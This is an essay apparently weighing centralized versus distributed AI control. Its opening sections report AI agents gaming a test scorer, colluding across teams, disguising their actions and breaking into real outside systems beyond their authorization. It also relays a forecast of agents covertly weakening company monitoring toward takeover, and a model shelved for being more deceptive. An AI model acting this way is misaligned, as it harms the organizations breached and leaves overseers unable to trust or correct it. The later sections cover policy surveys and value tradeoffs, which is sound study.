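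Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn about the automated scorer so that they could fool it, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Cotra was one of three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents disguised some of what they were doing.

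Cotra judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled the company.

That is a forecast, and the July agents showed no sign of aiming to rule anyone. They were trying to score well on a test, and Cotra says they made little effort to hide from people. But Finnveden's fear that AI systems will cooperate looks more reasonable now that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart have formed teams and made sacrifices for one another. This evidence is limited because all the agents came from one company, and systems trained by rivals to pursue different goals might be less likely to help one another.

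Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside supplier. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it online.

In separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its authorization in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

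In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The OpenAI agents' single-minded pursuit of a score looks a lot like the second fault. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. This is some evidence that different companies' models fail in related ways, as Demski expected. But the detailed cases all come from hacking tests, which give a model a reason to break into systems, and in Anthropic's cases the testers had also turned off the usual safeguards. Models may share fewer faults in ordinary use.

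OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users authorized and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Despite heavy competition, OpenAI held back a product it had planned to sell the following month. But it did so two months after a very public failure, and might have been less cautious otherwise. The case also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than its predecessor.

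### Fewer developers or more scrutiny?

Someone who favors fewer developers can point out that two of the world's most experienced AI companies failed to contain their own models. If these two couldn't do it, allowing 20 more to run similar tests looks unwise.

But a single project could have made the same mistakes. None of the explanations for the incidents depends on there being several companies, except perhaps that competition left less time for security. A single project that employed everyone with the relevant expertise might also have kept the failures quiet more easily.

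Outsiders contributed a lot to what the public knows. The British institute itself reported Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents, which the company found while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside review seems to have made the company check more thoroughly.

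The incidents all happened during tests, so a rule about which models a company may sell or publish wouldn't have prevented them. A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. Outsiders would therefore need to see what companies do before release, which is why Amodei wants evaluators to have access like an employee's and to examine training as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

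Such scrutiny gets harder as the number of developers grows. Three specialists spent six days investigating one incident at one company, and few people have the skills to do this work. Five companies could each have a permanent team of evaluators, but a hundred probably couldn't. This is a reason to limit the number of frontier developers, though not necessarily to one.

Evaluators also can't do much with what they find unless someone has the power to stop a dangerous project. Cotra worries that there may not be another warning as clear as July's, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up problems. If she is right, outside scrutiny needs legal authority behind it before the next serious incident.

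### What open models add to alignment research

Open models let researchers study misalignment without a company's permission. A researcher with the weights can examine a model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat someone else's experiment on the same system. A researcher who can only send questions to a closed model can do little of this, and the company may replace the model before the study ends.

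Open models should be very useful for alignment research if Amodei is right about today's models, though they are some months behind the frontier and might be too weak to show the faults that matter most. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and open models match the closed models of a few months ago. He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have achieved little for alignment, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

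Open weights are less useful for studying failures that appear only at large scale. A university can't run tens of thousands of agents on a frontier test, and publishing weights wouldn't have revealed what happened in July, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. Developers of open models also rarely publish their training data, which researchers may need to trace a fault to its source. For these problems, access to a few companies' records is more useful than another set of weights.

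Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks openness could also slow the race. In his letter to Amodei, he proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He expects the leading labs to help write any other safety rules and to benefit from them, since newcomers can't afford the compliance costs. His law would presumably slow development by making frontier models less profitable. But it would exempt models used only internally, so a lab could avoid it by keeping its best system in-house, where outsiders would find misalignment hardest to detect.

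Publishing weights also lets people undo alignment work. When hundreds of developers adapt the same open model, their versions are likely to inherit its hidden faults. The extra developers would then add little of the independence that makes several projects safer than one. But a researcher who found a fault in the original could warn all of them at once.

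## Who can be trusted with powerful AI: governments, companies or international bodies?

A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a model needs to warn somebody with the power to act. Governments have that power but often know little about the technology. Companies know the most but have commercial reasons to continue despite the warning. International bodies can seldom make anyone comply. Events in 2026 gave people new reasons to distrust both companies and governments. But people who distrust the same institution often want opposite remedies, so this distrust doesn't settle whether to centralize AI.

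### How the three compare

The table describes governments and companies in democracies. Courts and journalists can do much less about either in an autocracy.

| | Governments | AI companies | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Limited outside a few specialist agencies | The most, since they build the models and keep the records | Mostly borrowed from member states and companies |
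| Main incentives | Winning elections, national security | Revenue, staying ahead of rivals, reputation | Keeping the support and money of member states |
| Power to coerce | Police, courts, armed forces, export controls | Can refuse or cut off customers | Usually only what member states agree to |
| Openness to scrutiny | Legislatures, courts and the press, but with wide exceptions for security | Largely voluntary, apart from lawsuits and financial filings | Published reports, but much confidential information |
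| Removal or correction | Elections and court rulings | Shareholder votes (unless the founders control them), regulators, lost customers | States can replace officials, withhold money or leave, but citizens can't vote |

No institution does well on all five tests, and some strengths are also dangers. The coercive power needed to stop a reckless developer also makes a government especially dangerous if it abuses AI itself.

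Governments' lack of knowledge about AI is probably their easiest weakness to fix. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), US government lawyers told a judge in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. But Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models well enough to find misbehavior, so a government that hires specialists can learn a good deal.

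A country can also divide the work among several institutions. A company might build a model, a public agency might test it, and a court might settle disputes between them. People who argue about whom to trust with AI often assume that one institution has to do everything.

### Whom the public trusts

Public trust in an institution is weak evidence of how it will behave, since few people follow AI regulation closely. But trust does affect whether an authority could win cooperation.

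Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trust various authorities to regulate AI. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The table gives the results for the median country, so each country counts equally regardless of population.

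| Authority | A lot of trust or some | Not too much or none |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Countries differ widely around these medians. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, including 71% who had a lot of trust, while only 22% of Greeks did. In Germany, Indonesia, Australia and several other countries, about two-thirds or more trusted their own country. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that trust in the EU was only slightly higher in the nine member states surveyed, with a median of 54%, than in the other countries, with a median of 48%.

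In a 2025 Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI and 47% did not, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, but a Republican had just returned to the White House, so part of the gap may reflect who was in office. If so, some people's trust in a central AI authority could disappear after the next election.

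Another survey found less trust among Americans. The technology site dev.ua, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%, almost the same as Pew's median for trust in one's own country.

The wording of the surveys may explain some of the 13-point difference among Americans. Pew asked about trust in the country to regulate AI effectively, while the AI Index figure is about trust in the government to regulate it responsibly. An American who dislikes the current administration might still have some faith in the country, which includes its courts and state legislatures. But the surveys used different samples, so it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the wording.

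Pew asked again between February and June 2026, surveying more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trusted China more than its Western rivals to regulate AI. Pew added 12 countries after its previous survey, so these results don't show that China's reputation has improved.

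People can also think a country is good at AI without trusting it. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust.

The subject of a survey question matters as much as its wording, so a campaigner could choose the survey that suited them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality in the 37 countries Pew surveyed. In the same month, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism about AI outweighed concern in a Gallup survey, also of 37 countries.

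The Pew trust questions compare only governments, so they can't show whether people would rather leave AI to companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself. In the typical country, most people trust their own authorities with AI and fewer than 40% trust the United States, so a centralized global project led by the US would start with little public confidence abroad.

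### What companies did in 2026

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't find out until nine days after the email.

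Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The direct damage seems to have been small, since OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or deleted anything.

The delay had more than one cause, and each needs a different remedy. A law requiring companies to report a breach within, say, three days of discovering it would have removed most of the 29 days, but OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to notice the breach sooner. The Australian government was also slow to pass on a warning. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, so governments as well as companies can have an interest in controlling when the public hears bad news.

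Anthropic's October 26 filing to sell shares to the public raises the question of who could remove the people in charge of an AI company. Fortune described the company's voting structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a holding company carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

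The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and doing so won't reduce their voting power. They lose that power only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave.

The structure can protect safety from investors who want faster growth. A company whose shareholders could dismiss the board might find it hard to delay a profitable model for six months. But shareholders would be just as unable to dismiss the board if the founders made a serious mistake or began to abuse their position. The trustees could then choose new directors, but they would have to be willing to use that power against the founders. The trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow it to be amended.

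People who favor central control by a company have to trust a small group of individuals, and the trustees who are supposed to watch them, more than they would in an ordinary public company.

### What the US government did in 2026

The US government's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract that prohibited the Pentagon from using the company's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use." Anthropic refused on February 26. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the company's products.

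President Trump also ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had serious arguments. In a democracy, elected officials normally decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and a supplier doesn't get a veto. A Pentagon memo noted that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. It also raised the fear that the company might disable its software. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch." It argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous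 weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

The courts have given Anthropic only part of what it wanted. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. She struck down a designation under one law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

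On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a broader law from 2018. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

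On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thought the court would probably agree to reconsider, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

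A court partly restrained the government, but Judge Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation. Anthropic could afford to lose business and pay lawyers in the meantime, but a smaller company might have given in.

The government's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a letter that reached Anthropic on June 12. The letter suspended access for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, so Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

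According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because Anthropic had a product to defend and the government may have known something it didn't share.

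The government lifted the order on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). These commitments are sensible, but the company negotiated them while its best products were off the market, and no legislature voted on them.

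Anthropic said in its statement that government officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Someone who shares that view could support central control in principle but oppose giving more of it to an administration that doesn't explain its actions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies that summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

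An investigation like this can uncover what companies would rather keep private, and the FTC is using powers it already had. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs models. Given the Pentagon dispute, some people will suspect that the government is pressuring a critic. The subpoena to OpenAI, which signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the government penalized Anthropic, is some evidence against that suspicion.

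### What international bodies can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an international AI authority. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while the agency was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors didn't learn how large the program was until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought broader inspection rights. In 1992 it discovered that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false, but it couldn't force the country to cooperate. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

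The International Atomic Energy Agency has shown independence from its most powerful member. In March 2003, its director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded that month anyway, and later searches showed that the inspectors had been right. An international AI agency might similarly be honest and competent but unable to stop a major power.

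The agreements of November 2026 are much weaker than the IAEA's. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

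The promise to share alerts could still be useful. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in August, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach sooner. But each signer decides for itself what counts as serious and faces no penalty for staying silent.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has no power to make any state join it.

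International bodies look trustworthy partly because they have little power to abuse. An agency that could shut down data centers anywhere would need the same safeguards as a government, and citizens couldn't vote out its leaders. Requiring several rival states to approve each use of its powers would make abuse less likely, but would also slow its response to a real danger.

### Why distrust supports opposite policies

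Losing trust in AI companies can move people either toward centralization or away from it. Someone who learns that OpenAI took 29 days to report a known breach might conclude that the government should supervise AI companies much more closely, or even take over their most dangerous work. Another person might conclude from the same news that nobody should depend on such companies, and that more developers should publish their models' weights.

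Distrust of governments can also lead people to different conclusions. The Pentagon dispute could persuade them to keep powerful AI in private hands, because a company can refuse a government's demands and sue if the government retaliates. The June export order could persuade them to support open weights instead. Fable ran on a company's own servers, so the company had to switch it off for everyone, but anyone with a downloaded model could have kept using it.

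The Pentagon has a similar reason to like open weights. One of its complaints was that a supplier could change a model the Pentagon relied on. It would not have that problem if it held the weights and ran the model on its own computers.

The policy a person supports depends on whom they distrust least. Someone who distrusts companies but thinks their own government is competent and accountable may want state control. Someone who distrusts both companies and their government but thinks most members of the public are harmless may prefer open weights. A person who also fears that a few members of the public could cause harm with a pathogen won't be comfortable with any of these options. They might support a halt to AI development, but would then have to trust whoever enforced it.

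For this reason, new evidence of misconduct often doesn't lead people to agree. It changes someone's position only if it makes the institution they favor look worse than the alternative they had rejected. A person who switched from supporting company control to supporting state control after the Medicare breach might switch back after reading about the Pentagon dispute.

### Setting institutions against one another

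James Madison argued in 1788, in defense of the US Constitution, that a government should be divided so that each official's ambition limits the others'. Similarly, if no institution is reliable enough to act alone, dangerous uses of AI could require the consent of several institutions with different interests.

Suppose each institution blocks 90% of the abusive uses it reviews and mistakenly blocks 10% of the legitimate ones. The table shows what gets through under different arrangements.

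| Who has to agree | Abusive uses that go ahead | Legitimate uses that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | 10% | 90% |
| Two independent institutions | 1% | 81% |
| Three independent institutions | 0.1% | 73% |
| Three institutions that always decide alike | 10% | 90% |

Requiring approval from three independent institutions instead of one makes abuse a hundred times rarer, but it blocks more than a quarter of legitimate uses. That tradeoff is worth making for decisions like deploying autonomous weapons, but probably not for everyday business software. The extra approvals have no effect if the institutions always agree.

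The calculation also assumes that every institution must agree. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's refusal wasn't a veto because the government could turn to OpenAI. Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request. If a government can choose among three suppliers that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8³, or about 51%, compared with 80% if there is only one. So competition makes it easier for a bad government to find a willing supplier, although it also makes it easier for the public to leave a bad company. A law that prohibited the abusive use would bind all the suppliers, provided the government obeyed it.

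Critics of this approach object that the institutions may merge in practice, even if they stay legally separate. A company that earns much of its income from the armed forces has less reason to refuse their demands. Officials may protect a company because they depend on it or hope to work for it later. Emergencies make this more likely. A single national project would combine the builder, the customer and the regulator from the start.

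The events of 2026 partly support the objection. Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government as part of getting its models back, and Henderson warned that the Pentagon could use the supply chain label to make other companies comply. But the institutions also opposed one another publicly. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, a judge ruled against the president, one appeals judge dissented, and the FTC investigated both the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms and a rival that had made a deal.

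Keeping these institutions separate probably takes deliberate effort. Inspectors are more independent if the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. Courts can check the government only if they can see its reasons, which the June letter did not give. One government would find it harder to take over several frontier companies with different customers than a single company.

Open weights would strengthen customers' check on companies but weaken companies' check on governments. Anyone who has downloaded a model, including a government, can ignore restrictions the company adds later. If the Pentagon could download a model as good as Claude, no developer could deny it that capability.

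## How much of the disagreement is about facts, and how much about values?

Disagreements over centralizing AI involve both facts and values. For example, if the Pentagon could download a model as good as Claude, some people would be glad that companies could no longer overrule elected officials, while others would be alarmed that companies could no longer refuse them. The two groups might still expect the same consequences. But some apparent conflicts between liberty and security are really factual, because people disagree about whether a powerful authority would make anyone safer. When two policies look about equally dangerous, a small difference in factual beliefs or values can reverse someone's choice.

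### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. Suppose everyone accepts the chances of disaster in the first three rows. The other rows multiply each chance by how bad a person thinks that disaster would be and add up the results, so lower totals are better.

| | Central control | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse catastrophe | 1% | 4% |
| AI takeover | 5% | 6% |
| Lasting tyranny | 6% | 2% |
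| **Total if all three are equally bad** | **12** | **12** |
| **Total if tyranny is half as bad as the others** | **9** | **11** |
| **Total if tyranny is half as bad again as the others** | **15** | **13** |
| **Total if all are equally bad, but misuse under distribution is only 2%** | **12** | **10** |

The first three totals use the same facts and differ only in values. The last uses equal weights again and changes one fact, which is enough for distribution to win.

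Whether a factual finding changes someone's preference can also depend on their values. If tyranny is w times as bad as the other disasters, central control scores 6 + 6w and distribution scores 10 + 2w, where lower is better, so distribution wins when w is above 1. If researchers found that the chance of misuse under distribution was only 2%, distribution would score 8 + 2w and win when w is above 0.5. That finding would therefore change the minds of people who put w between 0.5 and 1. Someone who puts it at 0.4 could accept the finding and still prefer central control, which would score 8.4 against 8.8 for distribution.

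Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Vitalik Buterin in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, ranked AI escaping human control as his top worry, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. He suggested that people who agree that all these risks are serious, and disagree only about their order, might have more in common than they realize. Buterin agreed. Seeing this common ground may make the argument friendlier, but the table shows that people who agree on nearly everything can still want opposite policies.

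### Is lasting tyranny better than extinction?

People living under a tyranny are at least alive, and their descendants might free themselves. If escape is impossible, tyranny is harder to compare with extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a world an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia." 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that he counts it as an existential risk, alongside extinction, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

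Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* also treats inescapable global totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe, but argues against dividing futures neatly into excellent ones and nearly worthless ones, partly because different groups may end up sharing the future's resources. On this view, a regime that permanently ruled half of humanity would fall somewhere in between.

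Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2008) considered totalitarianism a "greater threat" than the catastrophes a world government might be set up to prevent. Wiblin was somewhat more sympathetic to people who consider centralized control the lesser evil, though he said he could be persuaded otherwise.

People who disagree about how bad a tyranny would be may be picturing different regimes. One person might imagine a government that keeps everyone comfortable but that nobody can remove, while another imagines one that starves millions. Asking both to rate the same tyranny, with the same cruelty and the same chance of ending, would help show whether their values differ.

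### Does liberty matter apart from its results?

Imagining a ruler who governs well helps separate the two possible reasons for valuing liberty. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes one such ruler, an "AI benevolent dictator" that cares for humanity and holds all the power. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go should welcome this dictator, if it could be relied on.

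The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to refuse. In his account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, central control does harm even if nobody ever abuses it. Adding one point for that harm to the original table would break the tie in favor of distribution, 12 to 13.

Buterin similarly objects that in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent Minds run a pleasant civilization, the Minds are completely in charge and the humans mostly act as their pawns. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replies that organizations and systems much larger than any person already dominate people's lives. If he is right, people have already lost some control over their lives, and rule by Minds would take away more of it.

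Bostrom (2019) gives security far more weight, at least in extreme cases. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He argues that if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens closely enough because it "values personal freedom too highly" would be failing the rest of the world.

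Bostrom also lists serious drawbacks. The system could protect despots from rebellion, remove the anonymity that shelters people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone more guarded. These are mostly harmful effects of surveillance, and someone who thinks constant watching is wrong in itself would add another objection. Bostrom says he hasn't weighed everything and offers no overall verdict.

Buterin's own defense of freedom rests partly on consequences. He argues that trying to agree on which offensive behavior to punish can do more damage than tolerating "weirdos and jerks." Someone who found a fair way to punish such behavior without doing much damage could answer that argument, but not Pettit's.

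*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a surveillance panopticon would be a bad idea even if preventing existential catastrophe were all that mattered, so its objection doesn't depend on valuing liberty for its own sake. It says a state that could watch everyone wouldn't need to stop pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might even create them. It also says cheap vaccines and protective equipment could stop a pandemic without surveillance.

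Critics replied in the comments that Bostrom's example assumes a weapon that would defeat such defenses, and that some activities might need intense surveillance only temporarily. The author answered that the outcome depended on relative costs. A virus that costs $5 per infection, for example, might require vaccines at $1 a dose. They could settle these questions without agreeing on how much privacy is worth.

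### How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable?

Wiblin put the chance of disaster from AI at around 10% and called that almost the most inconvenient number possible. He thought the benefits of faster AI would clearly outweigh the danger if the chance were one in 1,000, and that continuing would be crazy if it were one in two. Between those extremes, people who agree on the probability can disagree about whether to accept it. Buterin compared this to Covid, which was too deadly to ignore but not deadly enough for everyone to agree on drastic measures.

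Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for accepting a surprisingly large risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

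(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit would fall to 33% if medicine extended the remaining 40 years only to 60. Even this value question therefore depends heavily on a factual assumption about how much medicine could extend life.

People aren't obliged to take a gamble just because it raises their life expectancy. Even if launching a superintelligence carried a 96% risk of killing everyone, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Many people would refuse that bet, but unlike a patient who can decline surgery, they couldn't opt out if someone else launched it. Bostrom's later models account for people valuing each extra year less than the one before, and launching still often comes out as worthwhile despite high risks.

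In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent." He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65, so he objects as one of the existing people whose lives the argument is meant to extend.

Accepting a high risk doesn't settle who should control AI. In many of the cases Bostrom models, he favors moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone would have to make every leading developer observe that pause, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

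### How much do future people count?

The 97% figure counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if possible future people count too, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The two results are compatible because they address different moral questions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* itself says that an overall judgment would have to consider other important factors.

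People who agree about the risks of superintelligence can still disagree about when to launch it, depending on whether they count future people. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and waiting a year to launch it would lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Waiting would then save an expected 41 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today from extinction, while 62 million would die in the meantime, so someone who counts only living people should launch now. But if a trillion future people would exist only if humanity survived, waiting would also protect an expected 5 billion of their lives, and someone who counts them equally should wait.

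Concern for future generations can favor either central control or distribution. It might favor central control because only a strong authority could make everyone wait. But if civilization would recover from the misuse catastrophe in the first table and never from takeover or tyranny, someone thinking about the distant future might count misuse as only a fifth as bad as the other two. Distribution would then have the better score, 8.8 against 11.2 for central control, because central control's main advantage is preventing the one disaster people could recover from.

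### Who has to prove their case?

When the totals are tied at 12, the choice may depend on which side has to prove its case. The July letter's warning against "premature restrictions" puts the burden of proof on regulators. MIRI's researchers would halt the most dangerous work until somebody could justify resuming it, which puts the burden on developers.

Buterin favors technology by default but makes an exception for AI. In passages Nielsen quotes, he says he is very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down, partly because fears about limits to growth helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilizations in India. But he thinks AI could replace humans as the dominant species, which no ordinary invention could do. Nielsen shares the general unease but points out that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, including asbestos and DDT, even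 when they were very profitable.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people compare AI to. Five centuries of mostly beneficial inventions are a reason to let AI proceed if it is like the printing press, but if it is more like the arrival of a more capable species, the precedents are much worse for whoever was there before. Buterin told Wiblin that AI had so far been a tool, but that the trend was toward greater capability.

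Bostrom argues that demanding proof first can be dangerous, because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning before it was needed could be as short as hours or days. Governments could build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key, but says the risk might be worth accepting. Building the system carefully in calm times might also prevent governments from rushing out a worse one in a panic. Buterin has the opposite presumption. He sees too many plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that things turn out well.

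### Interests and outlook

People can also disagree because they would gain or lose different things. Commercial interest explains some of the positions companies took in July 2026, and national interest has a similar effect. Buterin suggested that many people might accept their own government becoming a world dictator, but would feel differently if it were a random major government. The chance of tyranny could be 6% in both cases, but they would mind it less if the tyrant was likely to be on their side.

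Ambition matters too. Buterin thinks some people building AI want to save the world but especially want to be the ones who save it. Self-interest is another motive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch sooner, so spreading those techniques would not always make the world safer.

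A person's general outlook can affect which probabilities they find believable. Wiblin suspected that trust in authority was driving much of the argument about whether AI could escape control. He tended to see governments as well-meaning and put this down to growing up in Australia, where the authorities made mistakes but seemed broadly benevolent. Buterin answered that he was from "Mother Russia" and described how the authorities there let protests happen, identified the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and visited them days or months later.

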